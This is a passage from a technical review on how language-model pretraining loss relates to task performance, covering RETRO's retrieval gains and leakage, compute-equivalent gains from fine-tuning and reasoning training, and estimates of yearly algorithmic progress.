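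*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides further support by comparing several ways of expanding a limited supply of training text. Models of all sizes, trained in all these ways, fell on a single curve relating validation loss to average accuracy on five tests. They also fell on a single curve relating validation loss to the loss on correct answers to maths, trivia and coding questions. So some changes to the data may not affect how loss relates to task performance, although averaging can hide differences on individual tests.

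### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when we separate changes to the data from changes to the model. The reversal on CoQA came from comparing models trained on different text, the change that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found to matter most. Patel and colleagues also compared families with different training data, as did Ge and colleagues. In a separate experiment, Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design on different proportions of the same sources, and at equal compute the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH. *Small-Scale Experiments* accepts that changing the data breaks the correspondence and recommends its method only for research that improves the model and keeps the data fixed.

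But models trained on the same data can also differ on tasks at equal loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration. The researchers generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate its irreducible loss exactly, and trained models until they had almost reached it. Most of the models learned to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. The researchers compared models that differed in size, training algorithm, or how long they had trained after the loss stopped falling.

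Models were usually tested by freezing them and training a simple classifier on their internal representations, for example to identify part of a sentence's structure. A network with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another. When trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks, the same network had a loss of 3.206 but scored 83.1% and 42.3%. Larger models beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the type of text. Longer training also improved task scores after the loss had levelled off.

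Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely increase the loss. They proved, under some assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training moves a model towards flatter solutions after it reaches the lowest possible loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on tasks.

This result doesn't contradict the correspondence as Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested it. All models at the irreducible loss give every token its true probability, so they would get the same result on any test that uses only their predictions. Liu's models had different internal representations, and a classifier could use some of these better than others. Language models trained on real text are also much further from their irreducible loss than Liu's models were.

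A related effect does occur in real language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. It fine-tunes the models, or trains them further on a narrower set of examples, and then tests them on reasoning tasks. Models with a lower loss before fine-tuning usually did better afterwards, but in three of the five groups, some with a lower loss did worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had also varied weight decay and found no effect, but they tested their models without fine-tuning. Models with equal loss may therefore be more alike in what they can do now than in how well they will learn from further training.

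Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious exception, because they can perform differently on tasks at equal loss before any fine-tuning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained such models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical texts. They varied the number of experts in each layer from 8 to 256 and the number active for each token from 2 to 16.

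Adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed steadily lowered both training and validation loss. Results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on HellaSwag improved along with the loss. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the loss on the answers first fell and then rose, even though the general loss was still falling. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at maths. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute during answering removed this difference.

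*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens because extra experts give a model more room to store facts, but each token still passes through only a few of them. The paper proves that one-layer models with experts below a certain width cannot solve some problems about paths through a network, however many experts they have, while a slightly wider ordinary one-layer transformer can. In experiments on real text, adding experts helped with factual questions about as much as enlarging an ordinary model did, but it helped much less with maths, where widening the model worked better.

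These results conflict with the claim that loss fully captures capability when the data stay fixed, but they are compatible with the narrower experiments behind it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models, and they tested knowledge and common sense rather than multi-step maths. HellaSwag is the only test they shared with Nakamura and colleagues, and both teams found that its results followed the loss. Nakamura's team also produced similar gaps between maths and factual questions by changing the learning rate and the initial parameters, so the type of task may matter more than the architecture.

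Equal loss is therefore a reasonable guide to equal task performance under these conditions:

- The models trained on the same text, or on versions of it that lead to the same curve from loss to score.
- Researchers measured the loss of every model on the same validation text, in units that don't depend on the tokenizer.
- The comparison concerns the models as they are, before fine-tuning.
- The task draws on knowledge or common sense. For reasoning in several steps, the models should also use a similar amount of compute per token.

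A new method can violate the last condition even if the training data stays the same. For example, a model that looks up passages while it predicts can read text that an ordinary model must remember, so its compute multiplier on loss has to be checked separately on tasks.

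## Retrieval: the 10x claim and the evidence on tasks

The 10x claim of December 2021 was about RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), a model that looks up passages in a large database while it predicts text. Lookups help a lot with some tokens and not at all with others, so RETRO is useful for checking how much of an improvement in loss carries over to tasks.

### How RETRO works

Borgeaud and colleagues gave a transformer access to a database of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. It held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion, which they round to 2 trillion, during testing. The model processes a text in four steps:

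1. It splits the text into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. BERT, an older and much smaller language network, turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Chunks with similar content get similar lists.
3. A search program finds the database chunks with the closest lists. It returns each one together with the 64 tokens that followed it in its source.
4. A small extra network, the encoder, processes these passages. The main network attends to them while it predicts the next chunk, much as a transformer attends to earlier tokens.

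While predicting a chunk, the main network attends directly only to the passages retrieved using the previous chunk. A search based on the current chunk would reveal tokens that the model has yet to predict. Passages retrieved using earlier chunks can still affect the prediction indirectly, because they influenced how the network processed the earlier tokens, to which it also attends. The network predicts the first chunk without retrieved passages, since no chunk comes before it.

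One test article was about *Great Circle*, a 2021 novel. For a chunk about the book's reviews, the search returned passages on the reception of other novels, which mentioned the magazine *Publishers Weekly*. The next chunk of the article named the same magazine, and RETRO predicted the name much better with the passages than without them. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, using only the text that followed each matching chunk gave 56% of the full improvement, while using only the matching chunk gave 22%.

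### 25x fewer parameters and 10x less compute

The 25x and 10x figures both compare RETRO with GPT-3. Borgeaud and colleagues claim, based on loss on the Pile, that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, with 25 times fewer parameters. The 10x figure is for training compute at the same level of language modelling, and comes from Rae and colleagues. In the announcement, they also wrote of "an order of magnitude fewer parameters" than a regular transformer, which fits RETRO's comparison with its own baselines better than the one with GPT-3.

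The figures for parameters and compute differ partly because RETRO trained on more text. It has 7.5 billion parameters and trained on 419 billion tokens, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. By the six-operations rule, RETRO's training took 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, 17 times less than GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³, which is consistent with "over 10x".

Rae and colleagues give the 10x figure without saying whether it includes the database and the search. Including them would probably barely change the operation count. If BERT had 340 million parameters, the larger of its two original sizes, processing the whole database once would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 6% of RETRO's training compute. The encoder processes four retrieved tokens for every token of text, but it is so small that this adds only about 1%. The search is harder to express in FLOP. An operation count also leaves out the 93 terabytes needed to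 index the database and the advantage of consulting 1.75 trillion tokens during a test.

The choice of GPT-3 as the baseline matters more. Borgeaud and colleagues also trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter transformer on the same text as RETRO, and it beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 16 parts of the Pile that they tested. The unweighted average over the 16 parts is 0.81 bits per byte for GPT-3, 0.77 for the ordinary model and 0.67 for RETRO. The ordinary model beats GPT-3 on that average with about one-eighteenth of the training compute, so the saving relative to GPT-3 can't all be due to retrieval. Some of it probably comes from the training text, a quarter of which was books. The ordinary model's largest leads over GPT-3 were on old books and computer code.

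Retrieval improved on that baseline, and Borgeaud and colleagues report that RETRO beat Jurassic-1 on 10 of the 16 parts and the much larger Gopher on 9. But to measure how much retrieval itself helps, we have to compare RETRO with an ordinary model trained on the same text.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano's forecast was for a few years later, and RETRO's result did not surprise him in any case. He compared the method to "googling relevant terms and then putting the results in context", and expected it to improve both the loss and performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

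He then argued that the effect on tasks was almost certainly smaller than the effect on loss, and probably much smaller. Most applications already have a way to give the model relevant information. For example, a company that wants a model to answer questions about a product can put the manual in the prompt, so a built-in search can add only what the manual leaves out. But when a model predicts arbitrary web pages, nobody has gathered the background material for it. Predicting web pages also depends heavily on knowledge and usually requires little reasoning, so retrieval should help with it more than with most tasks.

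After a comment from the user Veedrac, Christiano added that much of the gain seemed to come from memorising text nearly identical to the test text, which would help even less on tasks. He concluded that even a gain that met the formal definition of 10x in language modelling would be much less important for applications.

He expected such large gains to become rarer because he thought that within a few years companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on running language models and at least as much on improving them, so engineers would already have used the easy ideas. RETRO's results can't be used to check that reasoning, only what he said about tasks and leakage.

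### How much of the gain was leakage?

Veedrac objected that the RETRO paper admits to leakage throughout its test data but reports many results as if it did not matter. The paper's conclusion highlights Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles with especially heavy leakage. Veedrac thought the improvement on cleaner text looked fairly modest.

Borgeaud and colleagues had tried to remove leaked documents. They compared the runs of 13 tokens in each training document with those in each test document, and dropped the training document if the similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale from zero to one. This misses partial copies, because a web page that consists of half a test article has a similarity of only about 0.5 and stays in the database. One test article was a biography of the actor Daniel Radcliffe. The database contained a web page with almost the same biography, and RETRO could copy nearly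 all of two chunks from it.

To measure leakage, the researchers found the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with its ten closest passages and divided the run's length by the chunk's length. They then recalculated the loss using only chunks whose overlap was within a chosen limit. RETRO predicted better than the ordinary model even when the limit allowed at most 8 consecutive shared tokens. The researchers concluded that leakage explained only "a modest fraction" of the gains.

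Their full results suggest that leakage, or at least close similarity to the database, explains much more of the headline multiplier. Two of their test sets have almost no leakage. One contains 23 Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited in September 2021, after the researchers had collected the database. The other, the Curation Corpus, tests how well a model predicts the summary of an article it has just read.

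| Test | Overlap with the database | Change from retrieval, largest model | Parameter multiplier, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | Heavy | Loss 66% lower | Over 40x for the smallest |
| C4, general web pages | Some | Loss 15% lower | About 13x for the smallest |
| New Wikipedia articles | Almost none | Loss 6% lower | 2x to 4x |
| Curation Corpus | Almost none | Loss 4% lower | About 1.3x |
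| LAMBADA, guessing a passage's last word | Not reported | Accuracy up from 69% to 73% | 2x to 3x |

The multipliers in the last column are estimated from the paper's scores. Each is the size of the ordinary model that would match a smaller RETRO model, divided by the RETRO model's size. The estimates are rough because the paper gives scores to only two decimal places and includes only four ordinary models to interpolate between. For the larger models, the ratios are also close to ratios of training compute, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

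On new Wikipedia articles, the multiplier rises from about 2x for the smallest RETRO model to nearly 4x for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It rises even though the gain in bits per byte does not, because ordinary models improve less with each increase in size and so need a larger increase to match the same gain. On this text, retrieval therefore comes close to Christiano's threshold but falls well short of 10x. It may help less on other new text, because encyclopedia articles are full of names and dates that can be looked up.

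RETRO's loss on C4 depended heavily on the size of its database. The largest RETRO model had a loss of 0.75 bits per byte with 180 billion tokens in the database, 0.71 with 900 billion and 0.66 with the full 1.75 trillion, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary model. About two-fifths of the total gain came from the last step, which roughly doubled the database. This would be expected if RETRO benefited from particular passages that a smaller database often lacked, though those passages could be useful sources as well as near-copies of the test text.

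### Copying and understanding

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at single tokens to find the source of the gain. They rebuilt a RETRO model with about 425 million parameters and used a database of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval lowered the model's loss by 11% overall, 42% on code from GitHub and only 3% on Wikipedia.

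They then sorted the tokens by how much of the preceding text also appeared in a retrieved passage. Suppose a passage contains "shortlisted for the Booker Prize" and the test text reads "nominated for the Booker Prize". If each word is one token, "Prize" has an overlap of four, because the passage contains "Prize" and the three words before it in the same order. A token that appears in none of the passages has an overlap of zero.

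- With an overlap of zero, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance.
- With any overlap above zero, it improved them on balance, and from three tokens upwards it hardly ever made them worse.
- With an overlap of five, the loss was only 6% of the loss on tokens without overlap.

Borgeaud and colleagues' 8-token filter could not separate copying from a deeper use of the retrieved passages, because a chunk can pass the filter and still contain many short overlaps with them. Norlund and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the loss even on tokens with short overlaps, and that almost all of the gain came from tokens in short or long overlaps.

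But copying can be a legitimate use of a source rather than leakage. In the *Great Circle* example, RETRO copied the name of a magazine from passages about other books, much as a person might copy the answer to a factual question from an encyclopedia. The token analysis is good evidence that RETRO mostly reuses wording and rarely combines ideas from its passages, but it doesn't show that the gain is worthless.

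The experiment has other limits. Its database was about 2.5% of the size of the original, and the researchers trained the model on only 6% of the training documents. They compared it to the same network with retrieval removed, not to a separately trained model. This could exaggerate the gain if the network had come to depend on retrieved passages, although the original RETRO did about as well without retrieval as an ordinary model.

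Norlund and colleagues suggested training with passages that have a similar meaning but different wording. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) describes a related experiment on ten models, each with a different cap on how many tokens a passage can share with the input. The cap applies only during training, and in testing the models receive whatever passages the search finds. A low cap gives a model little practice at copying, so the comparison can show how much RETRO's ability to use passages depends on having seen shared wording.

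### Nearest-neighbour language models

A simpler kind of retrieval shows how loss can improve without any improvement in reasoning. A nearest-neighbour language model stores a list of numbers for every position in a collection of text, along with the token that came next. To make a prediction, it finds the stored positions most similar to the current one and combines their next tokens with its own prediction:

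p = λ · p_neighbours + (1 − λ) · p_model

Borgeaud and colleagues built such a model for comparison and found that λ = 0.118 worked best. Suppose the correct token is a rare name. The model gives it a probability of 2% and the neighbours give it 90%. The combined probability is 12%, so the loss on the token falls from 3.9 to 2.1 nats. If the neighbours don't contain the correct token, its probability is multiplied by 0.882, which adds only 0.13 nats to the loss. One successful lookup can therefore make up for about 14 failures. The average loss can fall even if most predictions get slightly worse, including those that a reasoning task depends on.

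Geng and colleagues (2024) tested nearest-neighbour models across 22 datasets. Retrieval improved perplexity and performance on tasks that rely heavily on memory, but it did not improve reasoning. Judging by the formula, this may be because the neighbours can supply a name that has appeared in a similar context, but may not contain the result of a new calculation. Neighbours from similar calculations will often contain the wrong number.

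This result may not apply to RETRO, which brings passages into its middle layers and can process them further before it predicts a token, whereas a nearest-neighbour model only adjusts the final probabilities. But when both searched Wikipedia, they performed similarly on Wikitext103, with perplexities of 18.97 for RETRO and 19.54 for the nearest-neighbour model, against 22.96 without retrieval. RETRO's index of Wikipedia took up 215 gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for the nearest-neighbour model, so RETRO could use a much larger database.

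### How the reply holds up on different tasks

The evidence supports Christiano's reply well when the relevant text is in the model's context. In the Curation Corpus, everything in the summary comes from the article the model is given, and the parameter multiplier is only about 1.3x. The multiplier is 2x to 4x on new Wikipedia articles, which also have almost no leakage but come without a source text. The Curation Corpus test measures how well a model predicts a summary that someone else wrote, which is not quite the same as writing a good one.

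RETRO's gain on factual questions depends on what it is compared with. Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a set of such questions, Natural Questions, and counted the answers that matched exactly. The ordinary model scored 30.4% without any passages, while RETRO scored 45.5% with 20 passages per question. But six other systems that combined search with a language model scored between 40.4% and 54.7%, and three of them beat RETRO by 6 to 9 points. The passages in RETRO's test came from a separate search system, not from its own large database. Access to relevant text clearly helped, but in 2021 people could already provide it in other ways, as Christiano had argued.

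Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) made this comparison more directly. They reproduced RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens, then compared it with ordinary GPT models and with GPT models that received retrieved text only during fine-tuning or use. They described the effect of RETRO's lower perplexity on task accuracy as still unclear, two years after the original paper.

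The evidence on reasoning also favours Christiano, but it is less direct. Geng and colleagues found no improvement, though they used a different kind of retrieval. On the maths problems in the Pile, RETRO's loss was only 1% lower than the ordinary model's, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the retrieved passages were unhelpful there. Retrieval cut the loss on GitHub code by more than half, but this is a poor guide to reasoning because programmers reuse a lot of code. Neither RETRO paper tested whether the model could write a new program.

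LAMBADA fits the reply less well. The task is to guess the last word of a passage from the rest of it, so most of the useful information should already be in the prompt. Yet retrieval helped as much as using 2x to 3x as many parameters, about the same gain as on new Wikipedia articles. Leakage may explain some of this, because the researchers did not report how much LAMBADA overlaps with the database. The smallest model also kept half of its improvement when they switched retrieval off. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the gain on tasks is always much smaller than the gain in loss on clean text.

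Retrieval also seems to help with open-ended writing, which Christiano's argument doesn't address directly. Given an opening about beavers, the ordinary model soon moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos, while RETRO kept writing about beavers. That is one example chosen by the researchers, but Wang and colleagues also found that RETRO generated better text than GPT, with much less degeneration into repetition.

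## Multipliers measured on tasks

Retrieval mostly improved text prediction more than it improved task scores. Other methods, such as fine-tuning, can raise task scores a great deal without making the model any better at predicting ordinary text. The compute multiplier for fine-tuning may then be 1x or less when measured on loss, but in the thousands when measured on a task.

### From a task score to a multiplier

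Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared methods that developers apply after the main training run. They called the multiplier the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, split optimally, and record its score without the new method.
2. Record the score of a model trained with the same compute plus the new method.
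3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A multiplier measured on a task is how many times more compute ordinary models would need to match a new method's score, rather than its loss. Suppose ordinary models score 40% on a science test with 10²³ FLOP, 50% with 10²⁴ and 60% with 10²⁵. A new method raises the score of the 10²⁴ FLOP model to 57%. Ordinary models would need about 10²⁴·⁷ FLOP to reach 57%, so the multiplier is 5x. Now suppose that on another test each tenfold increase in compute adds only 2 points instead of 10. The same 7-point gain then gives a multiplier of 10³·⁵, or about 3,200x. A huge multiplier can therefore mean only that extra compute does little to improve that score.

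Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they often had to settle for a minimum. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was over 20x. These are some of their other estimates:

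| Method | Compute multiplier | Compute to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26x on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; less elsewhere | 5x to 50x |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a verifier | Over 26x on a maths test | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5x on science, over 67x on maths | Unchanged |
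| The same, with a majority vote over many answers | Over 6x on science, over 2,000x on maths | Over 16x for science, over 64x for maths |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions, over 130x on some other language tests, no gain on many | Unchanged |

A verifier is a model that rates candidate answers. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the GSM8K maths problems in 2021, reported that verifiers helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. This 30x is a parameter multiplier, and it doesn't include the compute needed to write and rate 100 answers to every question.

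InstructGPT has the largest figure in the table because ordinary models are bad at following instructions and improve at it only slowly with scale. A model trained to continue text may respond to a request by writing more requests. Fine-tuning InstructGPT to correct this took about 0.3% of the original training compute. The 3,900x figure applies only to following instructions, and on many language tests InstructGPT was no better than the original model. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical gain, which was above 5x.

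### Better data, and the Gopher comparison

Replacing celebrity news with worked maths problems in the training text will probably raise a model's maths score. It may also raise the model's loss on ordinary web pages, because they are now less like its training text. Experiments that keep the training text fixed, as Gundlach and colleagues' did, can't detect such gains.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, argues that data improvements show up in benchmarks and applications but not in perplexity. It tries to explain the low cost of nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold drop. The essay tentatively attributes 6x to cheaper hardware, 5x to better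 learning algorithms, 2.5x to more efficient use of the hardware and 8x to better text. Only the better algorithms and text reduce the number of operations, so the compute multiplier would be 40x, or 1.7x a year. The breakdown is a rough guess, but it shows how much a saving in dollars can differ from a saving in compute.

In an online debate in early 2026, one commenter compared DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Each family used one training recipe across several model sizes. The Gopher models reached the same HellaSwag scores as the other two families with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter said that none of the three used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, and that nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explained the gap. By the four steps above, Gopher's recipe was about 10x better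 than the other two.

Better training text could explain why Gopher did best on HellaSwag. Its collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, which the other two families trained on. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text, and the collection also had 2.7 terabytes of news. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene, so training on more books might well help. Steady progress in algorithms explains the result poorly, because Gopher is the oldest of the three families. But DeepMind may also have used unpublished methods or better-tuned settings.

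Separating these explanations would require training a model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile, or with Pythia's recipe on Gopher's text. The training text is the more likely cause of most of the gap. DeepMind trained an ordinary model alongside RETRO on similarly book-heavy text, and its largest leads over GPT-3 were on old books and code. The 10x is a reasonable multiplier for Gopher's whole recipe on HellaSwag, but weak evidence of a better algorithm.

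### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. Developers usually start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it on examples of reasoning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward the model for predicting what a human author wrote next, so there is no particular reason to expect its loss on ordinary text to fall.

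In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Epoch fitted a sigmoid from training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. It then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about 9x. Epoch repeated this for two maths tests and several other pairs of models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Epoch thought the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

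That estimate combines the effect of reasoning training with the effect of the extra text that reasoning models write when they answer. Epoch AI separated the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking", and found that they contributed about equally. Because the factors multiply, an even split of 10x is about 3.2x each.

The second half requires extra compute for every answer. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and with extended thinking it wrote 10 to 20 times as many as without it. An ordinary model trained with ten times the compute would also need more compute to run, but only about 3.2 times as much per token if its developer split the training compute optimally between model size and data. The reasoning model therefore saves training compute but may need several times more compute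 per answer than the ordinary model.

The estimate also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is its predecessor with only reasoning training added, and that o3, a later OpenAI model, was built from GPT-4o, but neither is certain. The GPT models in the fit also improved in other ways as they got larger, so the curve overstates the effect of compute alone. This makes ordinary models seem to need less compute to match the reasoning models, and the estimate therefore understates the gain from reasoning training.

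The gain varied a lot between tasks. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier was four times higher on Mock AIME, a maths test, than on GPQA Diamond. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models were hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so the average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on everyday work.

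Compute may also be the wrong unit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reasoning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. Epoch AI accepts part of this point, noting that a very large multiplier may refer to a training run that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text. In that case, the multiplier shows how poorly ordinary pretraining improves a score, rather than how much compute anyone could save.

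No firmer estimate has replaced the one from 2025. Epoch AI's later overview, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, still gives roughly 10x for early reasoning models. It explains that developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining to work out a reliable yearly trend. The main published figure for that trend is an informal 3x a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

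### Does reasoning training make the pretraining loss irrelevant?

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining and post-training interact by training small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to play chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then practised writing out possible continuations, and finally learned to solve puzzles through reinforcement learning. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

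The loss on human games predicted well the puzzle score a model would reach after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster, by an amount roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a score without lowering the pretraining loss, but a lower pretraining loss still helps if the rest of the training stays the same. Because the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the base model, a multiplier measured on one base model may not apply to another.

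The size of an improvement also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt but hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each question on each attempt. It scores 10% with one attempt and 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, with 16. After training, it has a 50% chance per attempt on 81% of the questions and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt is now about 40%, a 4x improvement, while its score with 16 attempts is still about 81%.

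Shen and colleagues found that, on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

### Two yearly rates from benchmarks

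Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about 3x a year, measured mainly by loss. Two estimates from December 2025 used benchmark scores instead, and both were higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The researchers therefore placed every model and benchmark on one scale:

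score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score rises, and σ is the sigmoid. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

A better method raises b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). k averaged 0.168 across three series of Meta's Llama models, with four models from each, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

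Small changes in k change the result a lot. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The calculation also assumes that k never changes, meaning that a better method has the same multiplier at every scale. The LSTM and transformer experiments contradict that assumption, but the researchers lacked the data to test it.

The second estimate measures how quickly the training compute needed to match a result falls once someone has achieved it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was 16x a year, and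 an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was almost 60x a year.

| | Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much have methods improved among the most capable models? | How much less compute do later models need to match an earlier one? |
| Held fixed | Capability, and the effect of extra compute on it | A minimum score on the index |
| Distilled models | Left out | Included |
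| Compute used while answering | Not counted | Not counted; reasoning models run at their highest setting |
| Central estimate | 6x a year | 16x or 60x a year |
| Range | 1x to 50x | 2x to 200x, around Scher's overall view of 20x |

Distillation accounts for much of the difference in meaning. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, its teacher, and took about 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33x reduction in training compute for someone who already has BERT, but it would not have helped anyone build the first model at that level. Estimates of how fast a capability spreads should include distilled models, but they can be misleading in estimates of how much better the next leading model will be.

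Scher's lines are also based on few models, and the individual rates ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The highest came partly from Grok 3, which reached a score of 45 with a very large amount of compute about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with far less. That was too little time for training methods to have improved so much. When a critic objected to such outliers, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that these models were not responsible for the result, but still thought the method unreliable. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them with these benchmarks in mind.

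The catch-up rate doesn't include the cost of running a model. About 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, the same developer's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with a tenth of the training compute, which works out to about 40x a year. But the newer model used so many more tokens in its answers that it cost more to run.

The two estimates are closer than they appear from their headline figures. In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a method much like Scher's and found a median of about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 400x. Epoch AI's later best guess, which includes training after the main run, is also 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. A direct comparison of two models gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, which implies 2x to 5x a year. Task scores probably give a higher rate than loss, but none of these estimates is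 precise to within a factor of several.

### Measures with their own units

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long people take to do the task. An increase in the horizon from one hour to four is a 4x gain, or two doublings, and takes eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. This gain doesn't mean that the model works four times as fast or uses four times the compute.

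We can make a rough conversion. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises with their capability score (R² = 0.85):

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Since C rises by 0.168 · ln F, the horizon grows as F^(3.69 × 0.168), or F^0.62. Four times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.4, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 4.2. A 4x longer horizon therefore corresponds to about 9x the compute, and the k values from the separate Llama series give a range of 7x to 23x. The conversion combines two uncertain fits, but it shows why "4x" on METR's measure is a much larger improvement than "4x" in compute.

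The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the Rosetta Stone method to newer data and reports the result in points. A "4x" improvement in points has no meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. The original Rosetta Stone paper set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, about 1.7 times as much. If zero were set at the level of Claude 2.0, which scores 1.40, they would score 0.20 and 1.25, and GPT-5's score would be about six times GPT-4's.

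Differences between scores are more useful. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It makes sense to say that the pace nearly doubled, because moving the scale's zero point leaves both rates unchanged, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor.

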